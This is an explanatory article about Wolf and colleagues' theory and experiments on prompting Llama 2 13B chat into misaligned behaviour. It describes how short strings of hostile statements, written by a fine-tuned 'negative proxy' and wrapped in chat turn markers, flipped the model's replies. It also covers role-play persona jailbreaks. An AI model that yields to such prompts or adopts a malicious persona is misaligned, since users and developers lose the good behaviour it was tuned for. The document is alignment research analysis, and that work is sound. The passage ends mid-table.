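# Yotam Wolf and coauthors' experiments on prompting chat models into misaligned behaviour

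## What did the theory predict, and where do personas come in?

Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB) is a mathematical theory of how prompts can bring out behaviour that a language model's developers have tried to train away. Yotam Wolf, Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proposed it in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, which they posted to arXiv as a preprint in April 2023. Wolf and Wies, the two lead authors, worked at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, as did Shashua, while Levine worked at AI21 Labs. After several revisions, they published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024, with Oshri Avnery as a fifth author.

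A base model, which has only been through pretraining, learns from a vast body of text that includes insults, falsehoods and bigotry, and it can reproduce all of it. Developers then tune the model on human judgements of its answers, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the resulting chat model produces the bad material far less often. Wolf and colleagues wanted to know whether prompts could still bring out behaviour that tuning had made rare. Under the theory's assumptions, every bad behaviour whose probability stays above zero has a prompt that brings it out, and that prompt need not be very long.

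### The model as a mixture

The theory starts from the training data. In the slides for their ICML talk, Wolf and colleagues describe a model as having learned from many sources, such as GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia, each with its own probabilities for what text comes next. Some sources display bad behaviour. Put those in one group and the rest in another, and the model becomes a weighted sum of two parts:

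P = αP− + (1−α)P+

P is the probability the model gives to a stretch of text with no prompt before it. P− is the negative component, the badly behaved part, and P+ is the positive component. The prior weight α is the negative component's share of P. In a well-tuned chat model α is tiny, but the theory assumes it is above zero.

To measure how badly a part behaves, the theory assumes a scoring rule for each behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A courteous suggestion to stop trying to quit smoking, for example, scores high on politeness but low on helpfulness. The behaviour expectation is the average score of the model's responses on one behaviour. In the experiments, each score is either 0 or 1, so the behaviour expectation is the share of responses judged good.

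Any distribution can be split in two like this, so the equation alone is a weak assumption. The theory adds two conditions. The first is that P− stays bad, meaning that its average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before. The second is that P− and P+ stay different from each other, which requires a measure of difference.

That measure is the KL divergence, which is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier a text is under P− than under P+, averaged over many texts sampled from P−. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. A value of 2.3 corresponds to text ten times likelier under P−, and a value of 20 to text about half a billion times likelier. The distinguishability β is a minimum for each sentence. However much text from P− has come before, the next sentence from P− adds at least β to the divergence on average. The April 2023 definition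 was stricter and required this minimum to hold after every possible prompt. Critics dispute that real chat models have components like these.

### How a prompt shifts the weights

The equation for P describes whole stretches of text, prompt and reply together, and this is what gives prompts their power. A reply is a continuation of the prompt, so the weights that matter for it are the weights after the prompt. Wolf and colleagues give the weight of the negative component after a prompt s as

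1 / (1 + ((1−α)/α) · P+(s)/P−(s))

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to follow as odds. The odds of P− against P+ start at α to 1−α. Multiplying them by how many times more likely the prompt is under P− than under P+ gives the new odds. The prompt changes the odds without changing the model's parameters.

Suppose α is 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt is ten times likelier under P− than under P+. The odds of P− start at 1 to 999, and each sentence multiplies them by ten. The weight of P− therefore rises from 0.1% to about 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% after one to five sentences. A user would notice little during the first two sentences, since about nine replies in ten would still come from P+. After two more sentences, about nine in ten would come from P−.

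### Theorem 1

The paper's main theorem turns this arithmetic into a guarantee. If a model has a negative component that meets the conditions above, then there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's behaviour expectation is below γ + ε. The ε is a tolerance. The prompted model is still a mixture and never becomes exactly P−, so the theorem promises only to bring its average score to within ε of the bad level γ, for any ε one cares to name. A smaller ε costs more sentences. (The final version prints this term as δ in the statement of the theorem, but the proof has ε.)

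The log 1/α term covers raising the negative component from its small prior weight to rough parity, and log 1/ε covers then bringing the model's average score within ε of that of P−. The log 4 comes from the proof, which uses a prompt with P+(s)/P−(s) below αε/4. Because scores run from −1 to +1, the gap between the two average scores is at most 2 · ((1−α)/α) · P+(s)/P−(s), so such a prompt keeps it safely below ε. Each sentence sampled from P− raises log P−(s)/P+(s) by at least β on average, so some prompt of the stated length must meet this condition.

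In the worked example, β is log 10, or about 2.3. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.6, which rounds up to five sentences. The first term alone, log(1/α) divided by β, gives three sentences. This is the threshold length, where the odds are even and the theory predicts that behaviour will flip.

The result is striking because the threshold length grows only logarithmically as the bad behaviour becomes rarer. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, with α at one in a million, the threshold in the example would rise only from three sentences to six. Wolf and colleagues saw a possible safeguard in this, since limiting the length of an interaction would rule out the longer prompts. But the threshold falls as β rises. If tuning cut α to one in a million and also made each bad sentence a thousand times likelier under P− than under P+, two sentences would be enough, fewer than before the tuning.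 They conjectured that RLHF has a similar effect, because it trains a model to tell good text from bad and so may make the two components more distinct. They did not prove this, and it remains a conjecture in the final version.

Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that anyone could find it. Wolf and colleagues partly address this in an appendix to the final version. They show that if the log ratio does not vary too much from sample to sample, most prompts drawn from P− will work once they are long enough, though the required length is at least twice that in Theorem 1. The experiments depend on this result because Wolf and colleagues sampled prompts rather than searching for the best one.

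### Three predictions

Nobody can extract P− from a real model, so the experiments needed a substitute for it. With a substitute, the same algebra predicts curves that can be tested against measurements.

The first concerns the distance between the model and P−. Give both the same misaligning prompt, a string of n sentences sampled from P−, and measure the KL divergence between them. The theory puts a ceiling on it:

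log(1 + e^(log 1/α − βn))

For short prompts, the exponential is large and the 1 is negligible, so the ceiling is close to log 1/α − βn, a straight line that starts at log 1/α and drops by β with each sentence. Past the threshold length, the exponential becomes small and the ceiling flattens near zero. A researcher who saw this shape could estimate α from the starting height and β from the slope.

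The divergence starts at its ceiling, log 1/α, only if P− and P+ are disjoint, meaning that P+ could not produce anything P− produces. Wolf and colleagues treat disjointness as an approximation that holds when β is very large. It fails in the worked example, where P+ can produce the same sentences at a tenth of the rate, so the divergence over the next sentence would start near 2.3 instead of at the ceiling of 6.9.

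The second prediction is about behaviour. With responses scored 0 or 1, the share of good responses after n sentences is below

1 / (1 + e^(βn − log 1/α))

This is a reverse sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs downhill: flat near the top, then a steep fall, then flat near the bottom. It passes through one half at the threshold length. A larger α moves the fall to the left, and a larger β both moves it left and makes it steeper. For the worked example the two ceilings are:

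| Sentences in the prompt | KL divergence to P−, at most | Share of good responses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.91 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 4.62 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 2.40 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

The two columns change at different times. By the second sentence, the divergence has fallen by about two thirds, while good responses have barely become less common. An experimenter who watched only the responses would see no change at first, then a sudden one.

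The third prediction is that an aligning prompt, text placed before the user's input to encourage good behaviour, delays the change. Such text is more likely under P+, so it shifts the odds towards P+. In the worked example, adding two aligning sentences at the start, each ten times more likely under P+, makes the starting odds 1 to 99,900. The flip then comes after five misaligning sentences instead of three. In general, the extra misaligning text needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt (Theorem 2), so a fixed prompt never fully protects against a user who can keep typing. The model's own well-behaved replies early in a conversation have a similar effect, so the theory predicts that a user will need more text over several turns than in a single prompt.

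### The persona theorem

In April 2023 Wolf and colleagues also described a finer version of the mixture, which splits the model into many components, each with its own blend of behaviours. They called these components personas. Each persona has a weight w, and the weights add up to one.

Wolf and coauthors proved in Theorem 4 that if one persona behaves badly and is distinguishable from every other persona, some prompt will make the model behave like it. The length of that prompt scales as log(1/w) divided by β, as before, but also grows with the logarithm of the number of personas. The proof needed stronger assumptions because a prompt that favours one persona over a second might favour a third even more. They therefore assumed that each new sentence sampled from the bad persona favours it further over all the others, whatever came before.

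The claim that drew attention was a corollary that a short prompt can bring out a rare persona if the persona is distinctive enough. For example, a villain persona might have a weight of one in a million, but each sentence of the prompt might be ten thousand times likelier under that persona than under any other. The odds of the villain persona would then pass even during the second sentence, sooner than for the more common but less distinctive negative component in the worked example. According to the corollary, invoking a bad persona takes a shorter prompt than evoking the same bad behaviour directly if distinctiveness grows faster than log(1/w) as personas get rarer, where w is the persona's weight. Wolf and coauthors expected this to happen where a model had captured a toxic persona very well in pretraining.

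For evidence, Wolf and coauthors pointed to public jailbreaks of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in which users got round its safeguards by asking it to play a malicious character. The abstract described the result as "experimentally demonstrated in large scale" by these jailbreaks. That somewhat overstates the evidence. The jailbreaks showed that role-play prompts could work on a commercial chatbot, but the corollary is about prompt length, and nobody had measured w or β for any persona or compared the length of a role-play prompt with that of a direct one. The prompts were also of a different kind. The theorem's prompt consists of sentences in the persona's own voice, whereas a jailbreak typically instructs the model to adopt the persona. In the theory, such an instruction counts only to the extent that it is more likely under that persona than under the rest.

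In the April paper, Wolf and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their assumptions were plausible for real models. They kept the persona theorem in the May and August 2023 versions. In the October 2023 version, they dropped it and added the prompting experiments, mainly on Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. They therefore never tested the persona claim. Theorem 4 in the final version is instead about sampling several responses and keeping the best.

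The theorem that the jailbreaks were meant to illustrate is gone, but Wolf and colleagues' published ICML abstract still cites users who trick a model "into acting as a malicious persona", now in support of the general result about prompts. It also adds the qualification that the proof holds "within the limits of this framework". The prompts in the experiments were strings of first-person statements of opinion and attitude, with no request to play anyone. They were written by a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned on negative statements.

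## How were the experiments run, and what did they measure?

Wolf and colleagues ran three experiments on Llama 2 13B chat. In Experiment 1 they estimated the distinguishability β by measuring how different the chat model was from a copy they had trained to behave badly. In Experiment 2 they gave the chat model longer and longer text written by such a copy and measured how fast the two became alike. In Experiment 3 they used the same kind of text and counted how many of the chat model's replies were still good. They used Experiments 2 and 3 to test the predicted curves.

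### The statements

The experiments used a dataset that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. It covers more than 100 behaviours, including political opinions, personality traits and a desire for power, with 500 desirable and 500 undesirable examples of each. Each example is a yes-or-no question about whether the model would make a given statement. Wolf and colleagues kept only the statements, which are short assertions of opinion or attitude.

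Wolf and coauthors published chat-model results for two behaviours. One is agreeableness, where a typical positive statement is that people deserve kindness and respect, and the negative statements express the opposite attitude. The other is anti-immigration, where the label names the negative side, so the negative statements are those that oppose immigration. The experiments track whether the model voices a hostile attitude or declines to, not whether it gives dangerous instructions or deceives the user. The appendix carries a warning about highly offensive content in some of the output.

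### Making the negative proxies

For each behaviour, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on the negative statements. This copy, the negative proxy, stood in for P−. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. As in pretraining, the model was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They report training on 450 of the 500 statements for five passes, with eight examples per batch and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

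They justify the substitution by appealing to the theory, which interprets the components as distributions over different parts of the training data. If the original model learned from text resembling the negative statements, a copy tuned on those statements should resemble the component that came from such text. This argument is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about Llama 2's training data that the experiments do not test.

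Wolf and colleagues checked that this kind of tuning produces models with clearly different tendencies. They tuned one copy on good statements and another on bad ones, then classified each statement by which copy gave it the higher probability. The classification was 100% accurate for agreeableness and anti-immigration. Accuracy was typically above 95% across 100 behaviours, though among the ten they list it fell as low as 80%, for the desire to acquire data. These figures are for LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, so they support the method in general rather than the particular proxies for the 13B chat model.

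### Two text formats

To keep the behaviour distinct over long stretches of text, Wolf and colleagues joined the statements in groups of three, in varying orders, before training on them. They did this in two formats, which gave two proxies for each behaviour. In the line-break format, each statement ends with a full stop and a new line, so the text looks like a list. In the turn-marker format, the separators are the markers that open and close a user's turn in Llama 2's chat format.

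The format mattered a great deal. Fed text from the line-break proxy, the chat model went on behaving well. Fed text from the turn-marker proxy, it became misaligned. Wolf and colleagues chose the format for each experiment accordingly:

| | What the chat model stands for | Source of the prompts | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | The positive component, P+ | Line-break proxy | KL divergence from proxy to chat model, and its variability |
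| Experiment 2 | The whole mixture, P | Turn-marker proxy | KL divergence from proxy to chat model |
| Experiment 3 | The whole mixture, P | Turn-marker proxy | Share of good responses |

The chat model thus stands in for both the whole mixture and P+ alone. This matters little with no prompt, because a well-tuned model with a tiny α is almost entirely P+. It matters much more with a long misaligning prompt, because under the theory the mixture should turn into P− while P+ stays good. Experiment 1 therefore needed a stand-in for P+ that would stay good, which the line-break format provided.

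### Experiment 1: how different are the proxy and the chat model?

To estimate β, Wolf and colleagues sampled a string of sentences from the line-break proxy and gave it to both models as a prompt. The proxy then generated 64 continuations of eight tokens each. For each continuation, they divided the probability the proxy gave it by the probability the chat model gave it, and took the logarithm. The mean of the 64 logarithms estimates the KL divergence after that prompt. They averaged these estimates over ten sampled strings at each length. They could not calculate the divergence exactly because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10³⁶ eight-token continuations.

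For agreeableness, the divergence stayed large as the prompts grew. Wolf and colleagues put the lower bound of the measurements at about 20, their estimate of β, and the upper bound at about 30, which they call β′. Over eight tokens, a divergence of 20 averages 2.5 per token, so a typical token in the continuation was about twelve times more likely under the proxy than under the chat model.

β is defined for a whole sentence, and most sentences are longer than eight tokens. For those sentences, the true figure would be at least as high as the eight-token estimate, because the divergence over a text is never smaller than the divergence over its opening.

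They also measured how much the log ratio varies from one sampled prompt to another, because the theory's results for randomly sampled prompts depend on this variance. They drew 30 sequences from the proxy, computed the log ratio for each whole sequence, and tracked the variance across the 30 as the sequences got longer. The measured variance stayed below a straight line rising by about 50 per sentence, which gives σ² = 50 as the theory's cap on the variance added by each sentence.

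A variance of 50 is small relative to a β of 20. After three sentences, the log ratio would average at least 60, with a standard deviation of at most about 12, so nearly every prompt sampled from the proxy would be far more likely under the proxy than under the chat model.

Wolf and colleagues were also interested in two ratios, β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35, because these govern how much an aligning prompt helps. In Theorem 2, an aligning prompt of m sentences raises the guaranteed length of the misaligning prompt by

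(β′/β)m + (σ/β)√(m/δ) + 1

sentences, where δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 0.1 and four aligning sentences, the first term is 6 and the second about 2.2. The term proportional to the aligning prompt's length therefore dominates, as they intended to show. Their figures are not entirely consistent, though. Where they summarise plausible parameter values for the LLaMA family, they put β′/β between 2 and 3, a range that excludes their own 1.5 for agreeableness.

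#### The check with a neutral prefix

The guarantees for aligning prompts and conversations need a stronger condition than Theorem 1 does. The two components must stay distinguishable after any earlier text that ends with a negative sentence. To test this condition, Wolf and colleagues gave both models a neutral passage followed by one negative sentence, then repeated the measurement.

During the neutral passage, the divergence was lower than it had been with no prompt. It rose to about its earlier level at the negative sentence, and the estimate of β was again about 20. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the negative sentences produce the high divergence. This sensible reading suggests that the proxy differs from the chat model mainly where the behaviour in question comes up. But the condition covers every possible prefix, and they show examples for specific prefixes only.

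### Experiment 2: does the chat model converge on the proxy?

To test the predicted fall in divergence, Wolf and colleagues computed it as in Experiment 1, with 64 continuations of eight tokens and an average over ten sequences. The main change was that they took the prompts from the turn-marker proxy. They counted prompt length in sentences that ended with the marker closing a user's turn.

For agreeableness, the divergence started near 30, which means that a typical opening from the proxy is about ten trillion times likelier under the proxy than under the unprompted chat model. The divergence then fell steeply towards zero. The fall was nearly linear over the first three sentences, so Wolf and colleagues fitted a line to it and used the line to estimate log 1/α and β. They report that log 1/α divided by β is 3, so the fitted threshold length is three sentences.

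A starting height of 30 and a threshold of 3 sentences imply a slope of about 10 per sentence, half the β of 20 from Experiment 1, which used the line-break proxy. The implied prior weight α is about one in ten trillion. Wolf and colleagues warn against taking such values literally, because the proxy is not a true component of the chat model and because the formula behind the fit is an upper bound, so real measurements could be well below it. The threshold is more reliable than α or β alone, since it is roughly where the fitted line reaches zero.

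They repeated the measurement with a default aligning prompt placed before the misaligning text. The name suggests that this was the standard system prompt Meta published with Llama 2, a paragraph asking for helpful, respectful and honest answers. The chat model received the aligning prompt, but the proxy did not. With it, the chat model needed a longer misaligning prompt to come as close to the proxy as it had without one.

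### Experiment 3: do the replies turn bad?

A falling divergence shows that the chat model's probabilities are moving towards the proxy's, but not what a user would see, so Wolf and colleagues also had to read the chat model's replies. They sampled ten prompts from the turn-marker proxy, each at least ten sentences long, and collected 32 responses from the chat model after every sentence. Each time, the chat model had to continue from the hostile statements it had been given so far.

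Wolf and colleagues then labelled each response by hand as positive or negative on the behaviour, judging only the first sentence. A reply that opened with an apology and a refusal counted as positive, whatever followed. They note that the second sentence could be positive or negative, depending on how long the misaligning prompt was. Judging only the first sentence fits the theory, which scores single sentences, but it could miss replies that begin well and then deteriorate, or the reverse.

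The design gives 320 responses at each prompt length, 32 to each of ten prompts, or 3,200 over the first ten sentences. These totals overstate the independent evidence, because 32 responses to the same prompt mostly show how that one prompt works. If each prompt produced either all good or all bad replies, a reading of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. An error of that size need not change the broad shape of the curve, but it makes the exact midpoint less certain.

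After one sentence of misaligning text, all the responses were still good. As the prompts grew longer, the share of good responses fell along a curve that Wolf and colleagues describe as a reverse sigmoid. They report that the model became misaligned at a length close to the fitted threshold of three sentences. Bad responses displayed the negative behaviour, while good ones tried to avoid it, typically by apologising and declining to help.

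The default aligning prompt shifted the curve to the right by about one sentence. It delayed the change but did not prevent it.

Wolf and colleagues released their code, the generated prompts, and the responses with their classification of each one, so readers can check the labels.

### Anti-immigration beside agreeableness

Wolf and colleagues repeated all three experiments for anti-immigration and described most of the results by comparison with agreeableness. In Experiment 1, β was almost twice as large for agreeableness as for anti-immigration, which puts β for anti-immigration a little above 10. In Experiment 2, the slope for agreeableness was again about twice as large, which puts the slope for anti-immigration at about 5 per sentence.

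They do not state a separate starting height for anti-immigration in the text, but they give 18 to 30 as the range of log 1/α for the two behaviours. Since agreeableness started near 30, the 18 presumably belongs to anti-immigration. On that reading, the results compare as follows:

| | Agreeableness | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: β | about 20 | a little over 10 |
| Experiment 2: starting divergence | about 30 | about 18 |
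| Experiment 2: drop per sentence | about 10 | about 5 |
| Experiment 2: threshold length | 3 sentences | about 3.6 sentences |
| Experiment 3: good responses after one sentence | all | all |

Log ratios also varied more across sampled prompts for anti-immigration than for agreeableness. Wolf and colleagues say that the "similarity" was about half as large for agreeableness, but they don't specify whether they mean σ or σ². If they mean σ², it would be about 100 for anti-immigration, and σ/β would be a little under 1, which fits the upper end of their reported range of 0.35 to 1.

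The two thresholds are close even though the starting divergence is 18 for anti-immigration and 30 for the other behaviour. This difference implies that the negative component's prior weight is about 160,000 times larger for anti-immigration, which alone would make that behaviour much easier to bring out. But each sentence of the anti-immigration prompt shifts the log-odds only half as far, which more than offsets the larger prior weight.

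## How closely do the measurements match the theory?

Theory and measurement agree best on the threshold length. For agreeableness, the chat model's replies turned bad at a prompt length of about three sentences, the length Wolf and colleagues had read off the KL divergence line. They fitted that line to probabilities, not to the labelled replies, so the two numbers could have differed. Their ICML slides show the predicted formula beside the measured curve but give no measure of fit.

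### How independent is the check?

Two models that give nearly the same probability to every possible reply must also give good replies about equally often. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, sets the limit: the two shares can differ by at most the square root of half the divergence. At a divergence of 0.1 that is 22 percentage points, and at 0.02 it is 10. The negative proxy existed to write hostile text. Once the chat model's divergence from it was close to zero, most of the chat model's replies had to be hostile too. (The divergence covers only eight tokens and the labels cover a whole first sentence, but an apology usually shows within eight tokens.)

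After one sentence, where the fitted line is still near a divergence of 20, every reply was good. Pinsker's inequality did not guarantee this, because it allows any difference between the chat model and the proxy above a divergence of 2. The replies could have turned bad much earlier if the chat model had expressed hostile attitudes in its own words while its probabilities were still far from the proxy's. This is the more informative half of the result, because the theory could have failed here.

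The agreement also depends on taking β and the starting divergence from the same curve. Experiment 1, which used line-break text, gave a β of about 20. With that value, the starting divergence of 30 would give a threshold of 1.5 sentences instead of three.

The theorems guarantee less than the fitted threshold suggests. With log(1/α) at 30, β at 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, Theorem 1 guarantees that some four-sentence prompt will produce the misaligned behaviour. For prompts sampled at random, as in the experiments, the guarantee starts at seven sentences or more. A change at about three sentences is compatible with both guarantees, but the formula it matches is an approximation that has not been proved for a typical sampled prompt.

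### The shape of the curve

The fitted values imply a very abrupt change. With log(1/α) at 30 and β at 10, the ceiling on good responses falls from 99.995% at two sentences to 50% at three and 0.005% at four. Wolf and colleagues describe the measured curve as a reverse sigmoid centred near the threshold, but they do not estimate its slope, although the steepness of the drop is the strongest prediction from the fitted values.

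The formula gives an upper limit on the share of good responses, so a gentler curve would contradict it only where the curve was above that limit. At two sentences, 90% good responses would be within the limit. At four sentences, the limit is about one good response in 22,000. The experiment collected 320 responses, so even one good response there would be far above the limit.

One possible reason for a gentler curve is averaging. Some sampled prompts favour the negative component more strongly than others, so each prompt has its own threshold, and the average over ten prompts falls more gradually than any one of them. The variance from Experiment 1 gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that each sentence adds 10 to the log-odds on average, with a variance of 50, and that the totals follow a normal distribution:

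| Sentences in the prompt | Ceiling, if all prompts are alike | Average good responses, if prompts vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 99.995% | 84% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.005% | 24% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 10% |
| 6 | under 0.001% | 4% |

The values in the right-hand column follow a reverse sigmoid, which fits the finding that all replies were good after one sentence. They are only a rough guide, because the variance of 50 is a cap and comes from the other text format, but they show that a gradual average curve would not refute the theory. If averaging explains the gradual curve, each individual prompt should go from nearly all good replies to nearly all bad ones within about a sentence. This can be checked with the released labels, which cover 32 replies per prompt at each length.

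The proxy is another possible explanation. Part of the starting divergence of 30 must reflect the proxy's habits of wording and layout, which have little to do with agreeableness. If the chat model picks up the layout quickly and the hostility more slowly, the divergence will fall faster than the behaviour changes. For instance, if the response curve passed through 90%, 50% and 10% at two, three and four sentences, β would be 2.2 and log(1/α) would be 6.6. Both values are far from the fitted ones, but the threshold would still be three sentences.

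The fitted values also conflict with each other. If the negative component has weight α, the model must give any text at least α times the probability that the component gives it. The log ratio of the component's probability to the model's therefore can't exceed log(1/α) over a whole prompt. On the fitted line, the divergence is about 30 for the first sentence, 20 for the second and 10 for the third, a total of 60. A true component with those divergences would need a log(1/α) of at least 60, twice the fitted value.

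The conflict comes from the disjointness approximation, which Wolf and colleagues used to estimate log(1/α) from the starting height of the divergence. If P+ could never produce a sentence from P−, one such sentence would rule P+ out, and the divergence would drop to zero at once instead of over three sentences. The threshold still holds, because in any mixture of this kind the behaviour has changed by the time the divergence reaches zero. For the same reason, the match in thresholds gives little support to the particular values of α and β.

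### The aligning prompt

The default aligning prompt delayed misalignment by about one sentence, which Wolf and colleagues present as similar to Theorem 2's prediction. The first term in the theorem's formula for the extra misaligning text, (β′/β)m, offsets the average effect of the aligning prompt. On average, each aligning sentence moves the log-odds towards P+ by at most β′, and each misaligning sentence moves them back by at least β. The second term, (σ/β)√(m/δ), covers aligning prompts that favour P+ more than average. The final 1 counts an opening negative sentence, which the proof uses to make the two components distinguishable again after the aligning text.

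With the measured ratios of 1.5 and 0.35 and δ = 0.1, a one-sentence aligning prompt adds 3.6 sentences to the guarantee, and a five-sentence prompt adds 11. Elsewhere, the paper gives a range of 2 to 3 for β′/β, which would raise the five-sentence figure to between 13 and 18. The measured delay was about one sentence.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which gives a length at which some misaligning prompt is certain to exist (apart from the chance δ) but doesn't rule out a shorter one. A delay of zero would also have been compatible with the theorem, as would a delay of eight with a five-sentence aligning prompt. Even a delay of 20 would not have refuted it, since the ten sampled prompts could all have failed while a better one existed. The result is therefore a very weak test of the theorem.

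At a slope of 10 per sentence, a one-sentence delay means that this aligning prompt as a whole moved the log-odds by about 10. If the prompt had five sentences, each contributed about 2, compared with the 30 that β′ allows. The effect may be this small partly because the theorem assumes an aligning prompt sampled from P+, whereas developers write default prompts as instructions.

The theorem's more distinctive claim is that the extra misaligning text needed grows in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt. Testing this would require aligning prompts of several lengths, but Wolf and colleagues report results for only one.

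### Same model, different format

The effect of the text format is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory. Length alone did not determine whether the chat model became misaligned. Text from the line-break proxy did not misalign it at any length tested, but text from the turn-marker proxy did after about three sentences. Both proxies came from the same kind of fine-tuning on the same negative statements.

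Wolf and colleagues explain in an appendix that they picked each format for its effect on the chat model. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but Experiments 2 and 3 therefore show what happens with a format already known to work. The experiments do not measure how often text from a badly behaved source would work in general.

The resistance is surprising if the numbers from Experiment 1 are taken at face value. At a β of 20, two sentences of line-break text would move the log-odds by 40, more than enough to overcome a starting deficit of 30. The line-break text should then have worked sooner than the turn-marker text.

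A defender of the theory can reply that the line-break proxy is not a component of the chat model. The cap on the total log ratio supports this. If the divergence stays at 20 or more for ten sentences, the total reaches at least 200, and the proxy's weight in the chat model can be no more than e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. If it stayed there forever, the weight would have to be zero. When they discuss the theory's limits, Wolf and colleagues similarly treat the line-break case as an example of two distributions that remain distinguishable, and the turn-marker case as one where the distinction fades and the chat model becomes misaligned as a result.

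On this view, a prompt's effect depends on how much more probable it is under one of the chat model's real components than under the other, and the distance between the proxy and the chat model can be a poor guide to that. P− and P+ might both give a bare list of hostile statements the same low probability, and then the list would not shift the odds between them. The turn markers could change this. In Llama 2's chat format, text after the end of a user's turn sits where the assistant's reply belongs, so some of the hostile statements may have looked like the assistant's own earlier replies. A well-behaved component would rarely produce such replies, so they would shift the odds towards P−. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it.

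The line-break measurements give no sign of a late flip, since the divergence between proxy and chat model stayed large, but a defender could still say that the prompts were too short. In another appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax the condition on β and let the divergence between P− and P+ shrink as the prompt grows, in inverse proportion to its length raised to a power between 0 and 1. The evidence for P− still accumulates without limit, but more slowly. If that power were one half, a threshold of three sentences would become about nine.

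Either reply preserves the theorem but makes it less useful for prediction. Given the right α and β for a text, the theory predicts how many sentences will misalign the model. But the experiments obtained a usable threshold only for a format that had already misaligned the model, and β from Experiment 1 would have given the wrong prediction for the format that had not. Someone with a new kind of hostile text could not tell from these results whether three sentences would be enough, or whether any number would.

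### The base model and the RLHF conjecture

Wolf and colleagues also ran the experiment for both agreeableness and anti-immigration on Llama 2 13B, the base model from which Meta made the chat model. They used line-break text because the turn markers have no special meaning to a model without chat tuning. They sampled five sequences for the behaviour curve and collected 16 responses after each sentence. This gave 80 responses at each length, compared with 320 for the chat model. They averaged the KL divergence over ten sequences, as before.

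The base model hardly ever gave a positive response. Its replies were usually negative or irrelevant to the behaviour, so the researchers counted the negative replies and plotted the rest as "positive or neutral". A neutral reply from the base model is therefore not equivalent to a good reply from the chat model.

The base model began giving negative replies after a single sentence of prompting, when the chat model's replies were all still good, and its share of negative replies then rose smoothly. Wolf and coauthors describe the misalignment as quick but also call the decay of alignment "rather slow", by which they seem to mean that it began at once and then built up gradually. They compare this to in-context learning, where a model infers from examples in the prompt what kind of text should come next. The base model has no tendency to resist, so the prompt only has to make clear which behaviour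 the examples show.

The slope of the KL curve gave a β of 1 to 2 for the base model, about a fifth of the chat model's value on both behaviours. This is the evidence for Wolf and coauthors' conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinguishable. If β rises fivefold, log(1/α) must rise more than fivefold for the threshold to get longer. For example, a behaviour with a prior weight of 1% in the base model would have to fall to about one in ten billion in the chat model to keep the threshold the same.

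The comparison is weak evidence because the text format and the scoring changed along with the model. The change in format matters most. On line-break text, the chat model's divergence from the proxy did not fall steadily, so the method used for the base model, which reads β from the slope, would give the chat model a β near zero, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Experiment 1's method, which reads β from the height of the divergence, gives the same model on the same text a β of about 20 for agreeableness, ten times the top of the base model's range.

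Some of the fivefold difference in slope may also come just from where the two curves start. The base model was not trained to avoid hostile text, so its KL divergence from a hostile proxy presumably starts lower than the chat model's. KL divergence cannot go below zero, so a curve that starts low has little room to fall and can't stay steep for long.

Wolf and colleagues call the result a hint and note that it covers only two behaviours. They suggest it might explain why Perez and colleagues, whose statements they used, found that some undesired behaviours increased with more RLHF. The connection is loose because the conjecture is about how easily a prompt brings out a behaviour, and a lower α on its own would make the behaviour less common when there is no such prompt.

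### What went untested

Wolf and colleagues did not test two of the theorems in the final version experimentally, and their slides list both as extensions of the theory. One is Theorem 3, which predicts that in a conversation the model's own well-behaved replies slow a user's attempt to misalign it. The prompts in Experiment 3 contained turn markers, but the proxy wrote all the text between them, so they included no replies from the chat model that could have had this effect.

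The other is Theorem 4, on best-of-n sampling, where a system generates n replies and keeps the best-behaved one. This safeguard fails only if all n replies are bad, so it adds log n divided by β to the guaranteed prompt length. At a β of 10, choosing the best of 1,000 replies would add only 0.7 of a sentence. This prediction would be fairly easy to check, since Experiment 3 already collected 32 replies to each prompt at every length.

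All the models came from Meta's LLaMA family, and the results for the chat model cover two of the more than 100 behaviours in the dataset. Other developers use different chat formats and tuning. Changing the separator was enough to reverse the outcome on one model, so there is little reason to expect a threshold of three sentences to hold for other models.

Wolf and colleagues open their ICML slides with a request for help building a bomb, which an aligned model refuses and a misaligned one answers. However, their experiments tested only expressed attitudes. A model that continues a run of disagreeable remarks with another one might not give dangerous instructions after a similar run of text, and the α and β for such instructions could be quite different.

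## Do the results show that a chat model contains a hidden bad persona?

The experiments show that a few sentences of hostile text in the right format can make Llama 2 13B chat hostile, but they don't show why. BEB's explanation is that the model contains a badly behaved component with a fixed character, and that each hostile sentence is evidence that this component is producing the text. A simpler explanation is that language models continue patterns. A model given several hostile statements may produce another for the same reason that it continues a list of rhymes with another rhyme.

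Both explanations predict that behaviour changes with prompt length, and they can predict nearly the same curve. Suppose a model copies patterns by a simple rule, under which the odds of a hostile reply after n hostile statements are (n/3)⁵. The rule has a midpoint and a steepness but no components and no prior weight. The table compares it with the mixture curve calculated earlier for prompts that vary in strength:

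| Sentences in the prompt | Good responses, mixture | Good responses, copying rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
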